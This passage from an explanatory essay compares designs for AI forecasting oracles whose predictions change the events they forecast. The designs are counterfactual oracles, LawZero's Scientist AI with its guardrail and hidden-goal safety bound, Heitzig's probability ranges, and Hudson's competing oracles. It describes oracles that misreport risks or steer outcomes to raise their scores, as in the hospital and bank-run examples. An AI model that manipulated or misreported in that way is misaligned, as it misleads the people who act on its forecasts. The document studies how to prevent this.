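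This design could also save people work. Armstrong held a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. For example, a research team could ask what paper it would write over the next year if it never saw the oracle's answer. If the answer was erased, the team would have to write the paper so that the system could compare it with the prediction. If not, the team could read the predicted paper immediately. With one answer in ten erased, 50 such questions would still require about five years of work from the team. Comparing papers automatically is also much harder than checking whether a bank has failed.

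Counterfactual oracles are poorly suited to forecasting the arrival of powerful AI, because each level of capability arrives only once and a hidden forecast for 2034 can't be scored until about then.

An oracle that correctly predicts a world in which no one reads its answer could still mislead the people who do read it. Suppose AI would arrive in 2034 if nobody read the forecast, while most investors expect it in 2044. If publishing the forecast brings the arrival date forward by three tenths of that ten-year gap, AI would arrive in 2031. Governments that relied on the forecast would have three fewer years to prepare than they expected.

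## Oracles that take their own influence into account

An oracle can predict what will happen once people have read its answer, rather than what would happen if no one read it. On the bank-run curve, it then has to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%. Three recent proposals are meant to keep the oracle from making that choice while still letting its forecasts influence events.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

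LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Its planned Scientist AI has two main parts, a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and a Scaffold made of code that people can inspect. The Scaffold sends questions to the Predictor and selects which answers to release. The podcast host Robert Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no goals for the weather. The comparison suits a system without goals, but it is less apt for forecasts about AI because investors react to them, whereas storms don't react to weather forecasts.

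The Predictor learns from text, and much of what people write is wrong or self-serving. LawZero therefore plans to turn most claims in the training data into records of who made them and when. If thousands of websites carried the claim that AGI would arrive in 2028, the Predictor would learn that many people had made the claim, and would have to estimate separately whether it was true.

To allow for its own influence, the Predictor answers hypothetical questions. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain, developers ask how likely an event would be if the system were to answer q, even though it may in fact answer something else. The Predictor has to treat q as an intervention and not as evidence. A newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a run is normally a sign that the bank is in trouble. But if the Scaffold sets the number to 90% just to see what would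 follow, the number is no evidence about the bank's finances and affects only what depositors do. An answer q is self-consistent if

q = Q(run | do(published forecast = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. This is the condition f(p) = p, with an estimate in place of the true reaction function.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that estimating these hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. That could teach the Predictor that forecasts can influence what happens, but a game with a hundred players may be a poor guide to how investors would react to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

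Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, and they may not reward, penalise or select a version because of what its answers would cause or have caused. This rules out the kind of outer loop that produced steering in Krueger's experiments. Later events can still enter the next version's training data as ordinary records. If one version announces 90% and causes runs, the next version will learn from those runs, as with the newspaper's yearly retraining.

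The Scaffold chooses among the accurate answers by criteria that must be explicit and open to audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest several, including calibration, the gap between an answer and its own consequences, and the probability of some specified harm. On the bank-run curve, 10%, 60% and 90% do equally well on the first two, so only the probability of harm separates them. If the specified harm is a bank run, the Scaffold announces 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another option, picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closest to 50%, the Scaffold would announce 60%, which is the only one of the three that is unstable under republishing.

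If no answer is accurate, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. In the earlier example, a government halts large training runs if the announced chance of a capability reaches 50%. Announcing 49.9% is wrong by about 20 percentage points and announcing 50% is wrong by 30, so the Scaffold would announce 49.9%. The government would then let the training runs continue, and the capability would probably arrive. A criterion based only on accuracy can therefore decide a political question, in this case whether to halt training.

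A guardrail also checks each answer before the Scaffold releases it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit compared with giving no answer. Suppose a run has a 40% chance without a forecast, and the limit is 0.5. Announcing 60% raises the log-odds by 0.81 and announcing 90% raises them by 2.60, so the guardrail blocks both. It doesn't block an announcement of 10%, which lowers the log-odds.

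### How strong is the safety argument?

Training might by accident produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which could call a dangerous action safe when that served those goals. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

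If a vast number of Predictors with random settings were sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's dangerous share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

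R should be small because the harms that Bengio and colleagues consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor monitors a chatbot that could slowly damage its users' mental health. To harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a group would make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

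The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, but the tiny value for R depends on that assumption. A Predictor that wrongly believed flattery was harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 in some group had that belief, R would be at least one in 10,000.

C should be small because training contains no direct signal about which Predictors would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance that the number moves up equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could announce 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and would be perfectly calibrated. A Predictor that treats mirror-image outcomes alike can't do this, because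 any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the training process, rather than the Predictor, to have this symmetry, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly lack it. They concede that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra once one assumes a limit on C, so its usefulness depends on how small C and R are. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none would not confirm it.

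LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues also exclude malicious queries, data selected to steer the result, and groups of Predictors that influence one another. They have to assume that even an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, because many small risks could each pass the check and add up to a large one.

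LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a difficult case for that claim. One honest announcement that a bank run is 90% likely is enough to cause the run, without 10,000 coordinated errors, and it is exactly as accurate as an announcement of 10%. Only the guardrail and the Scaffold's criteria protect against this, and they work only if somebody has specified the right harm.

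Critics have also questioned the distinction between predicting and acting. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only learns from observations. Raymond D, commenting on an earlier account of the Scientist AI that drew the same contrast, replied that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. Such a classifier would play chess if someone used its labels to choose moves.

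This is a good objection to calling a system safe because of the form of its output. It is a weaker objection to the argument about training, since a system that learns from fixed records has less opportunity to become good at causing particular outcomes than one that developers select for winning. But a company that automatically carries out whichever plan the Predictor rates most likely to succeed has built an agent, even if the Predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent in such cases.

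### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig tries to remove the oracle's choice of forecast. In his startup example, the founder's oracle had to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. His proposed oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance to determine the set.

It isn't obvious what makes a set accurate. If a set only had to contain the chance that results from announcing it, the oracle would still have to choose between the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9, since both would qualify. The full range from 0 to 1 would also qualify, but it would be useless to the founder.

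Heitzig therefore asks for more. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" may decide to believe the top of the range, or the lower half, and act on that. The answer should stay correct however she narrows it, and it shouldn't contain any probability that no reading of it would bring about. If f(C) is the chance that results when people act on the set C, then C must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C contains exactly the chances of success that could result from acting on C or any subset of it. One subset is the empty set, which represents a refusal to answer. Every acceptable set therefore includes the chance of success without an answer, which is 0.4 in this example.

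Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, because enlarging a set gives it more parts and so can only add to the chances those parts produce. This monotonicity, which the theorem requires, holds however erratically people react.

The oracle can build the set by starting with an empty one. If it refuses to answer, the founder's chance is 0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the set. Announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31, so it adds that too. Announcing both numbers gives about 0.27, and so on. Under Heitzig's assumption that vague answers unsettle the founder, the resulting set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because no sequence of reactions starting from 0.4 leads to them.

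If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, the answer is often much simpler. Heitzig proves that, under three conditions, it runs from the baseline, which is the chance if the oracle gives no answer, to the self-consistent forecast that a newspaper would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting itself. The conditions are that the chance does not jump as the announced number changes, that it never falls when the number rises, and that announcing a range does not produce a chance outside those that the individual numbers in it would produce.

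On the bank-run curve with a baseline of 40%, the corrections are 35.5%, 30.4%, 25.0%, 19.9% and so on, approaching 10%, so the oracle announces 10–40%. (The curve falls very slightly between 0 and 0.7%, but the corrections never reach those values.) The chance of a run is 35.5% if depositors take the answer to mean 40%, and 10% if they take it to mean 10%, both of which lie within the announced range.

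The oracle has no choice left about what to announce, but its answer can be vague and depends heavily on the baseline, the chance of a bank run without a forecast. If the baseline is 59%, the oracle announces 10–59%. If it is 61%, the oracle announces 61–90%. So a small error in estimating the baseline can turn a mildly reassuring answer into an alarming one. The baseline also depends on how people interpret the lack of a forecast, since depositors who expect one and don't get it might assume the worst.

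Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which has to include every self-consistent number. In the startup example it gives a range of 0.1–0.9, and a founder who hears that has about a 0.41 chance of success. This version doesn't neglect outcomes far from the baseline, but such a wide range is hardly more useful than no answer. The designers still have some discretion because they have to choose which version to use, but they would choose before anyone asked a question.

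The hardest practical problem is estimating reactions to answers that the oracle has never given. It can observe only what follows the answer it gives. Even if it rounds to whole percentages, it needs an estimate for each of 101 single numbers and 5,050 ranges that it could announce. Heitzig leaves this problem open.

The rule also doesn't prevent harm. In the earlier example with more easily frightened depositors, a 40% forecast led to a 77% chance of a run, and correcting it would lead to 95%. Heitzig's oracle would therefore announce 40–95%. Under his conditions, the chance of a run would then be between 77% and 95%, compared with 40% if the oracle had made no forecast.

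Heitzig suggests that LawZero's Scaffold could use his rule to break ties. The Scaffold would have to change first, because it publishes a single number and his rule produces a set.

### Making oracles compete

When a forecast affects events only through one person's decision, an oracle can make a separate forecast for each option. But the oracle may gain by making the better option look worse, as in the earlier example of a company choosing between two projects.

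The same problem arises in a decision market, where traders forecast the result of each option and a decision-maker picks the one that looks best. According to Hudson, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts from a single expert.

In Hudson's hospital example, a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the oracle reports these risks honestly, the hospital provides the care and the oracle's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it claims instead that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care and the expected score rises to 0.82.

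Hudson's solution is to ask two or more oracles and score each one relative to the rest:

oracle's score = its ordinary score − average ordinary score of the others

For each option, the hospital relies on the most favourable forecast. If one oracle claims that care raises the risk to 95% and the other honestly reports 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the liar's expected ordinary score is 1.125 points lower than its rival's. If both lie, either one could gain 1.125 points by switching to the truth. An oracle that falsely claims patients do well without care also loses, because the hospital acts on the claim, which tests it. No oracle gains by making the outcome easier to predict, since that helps its rivals just as much.

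Hudson proves that the decision-maker gets the best option whenever no oracle could improve its score by changing its own answers. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of relative score can achieve that. Repeatedly comparing one half of the list of options with the other finds the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons, so the list can be long.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision-maker's choice. Models trained with ordinary scores got better at predicting the result of the chosen action, but their forecasts across all actions eventually got worse, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting. Models trained with relative scores improved on both measures. Relative scoring also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

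The proofs assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities. They also give only a weak guarantee about rejected options unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. Copies of one model might also be poor competitors, because if they always give the same answer, each scores zero whether or not that answer is honest. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding the rival's answer fixed while adjusting a model, but a capable model might work out after training that its copies will answer as it does.

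Competition is less suitable when thousands of people read a single forecast, a case Hudson's theorems don't cover. Suppose a newspaper prints the average of two oracles' forecasts about the bank and scores each oracle relative to the other. If one announces 90%, the other gains nothing by agreeing but can win by announcing 0%. The newspaper then prints 45%, and the chance of a run is 41.5%, which is closer to 0% than to 90%. The second oracle wins by steering events to make its rival's forecast wrong.

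### The same timeline from different oracles

Suppose the bank-run curve describes the chance that some AI capability arrives by the end of 2028, and that this chance is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. An investor is considering a data centre that costs $10 billion. It would bring in $30 billion, in today's money, if the capability arrives in time, and nothing if it doesn't, so building pays if the chance is above one in three. This investor alone is too small to change the chance, but the curve includes the combined reaction of everyone who reads the forecast.

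| Oracle | Published answer | Chance after publication | Expected profit from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximising | 100% | 94.6% | $18.4 billion |
| Counterfactual | 40% | 35.5% | $0.65 billion |
| Heitzig's range | 10–40% | 10–35.5% | −$7 billion to $0.65 billion |
| Scientist AI, if the Scaffold picks 10% | 10% | 10% | −$7 billion |
| Scientist AI, if it picks 60% | 60% | 60% | $8 billion |
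| Scientist AI, if it picks 90% | 90% | 90% | $17 billion |

The score-maximising oracle's forecast is false, but the investor has little reason to complain, because the investor builds and the capability almost certainly arrives. The people harmed are those who needed more time to prepare for it, or who would have been safer without it.

The counterfactual oracle leads the investor to expect a profit of $2 billion, about three times the true figure. Building is still worthwhile, but only just. If the data centre cost $11 billion, the investor would expect to make $1 billion but would lose $0.35 billion on average.

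Heitzig's range doesn't settle whether to build. A cautious investor would wait, and one who believed the top of the range would go ahead. If most investors wait, the chance falls towards 10% and waiting is the right choice. If most read the range as 40%, the chance is 35.5% and those who build make a small profit on average. The oracle leaves the outcome to investors, who now have to guess how other investors will read the range.

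With the Scientist AI, the investor can rely on whichever number the Scaffold publishes. The investor doesn't build at 10% and does at 60% or 90%, and each decision is right given the published forecast. A forecast of 60% is risky, though, because later corrections could lower it to 10%, and an investor who had already built would then expect to lose $7 billion.

The Scaffold can't use accuracy to choose among these numbers. If its designers count the early arrival of powerful AI as the harm, it will publish 10%. If they count deaths from diseases that AI might have cured, it may publish 90%. People disagree deeply about which of these outcomes is worse, whereas nearly everyone agrees in the case of a bank.

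Competing oracles would be little help to this investor, because their forecasts with and without one more data centre would be almost the same. They would be more useful to a government deciding whether to license large data centres, if it described each option in enough detail. If the "license" option left open whether the conditions would be strict or loose, the oracles could still influence which conditions the government chose.

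An investor who has already built the data centre has a direct financial interest in the Scaffold's criteria. Publishing 90% instead of 10% would raise the building's expected revenue from $3 billion to $27 billion. Auditors can check whether the code follows its criteria, but such investors will have good reason to lobby whoever writes the criteria.
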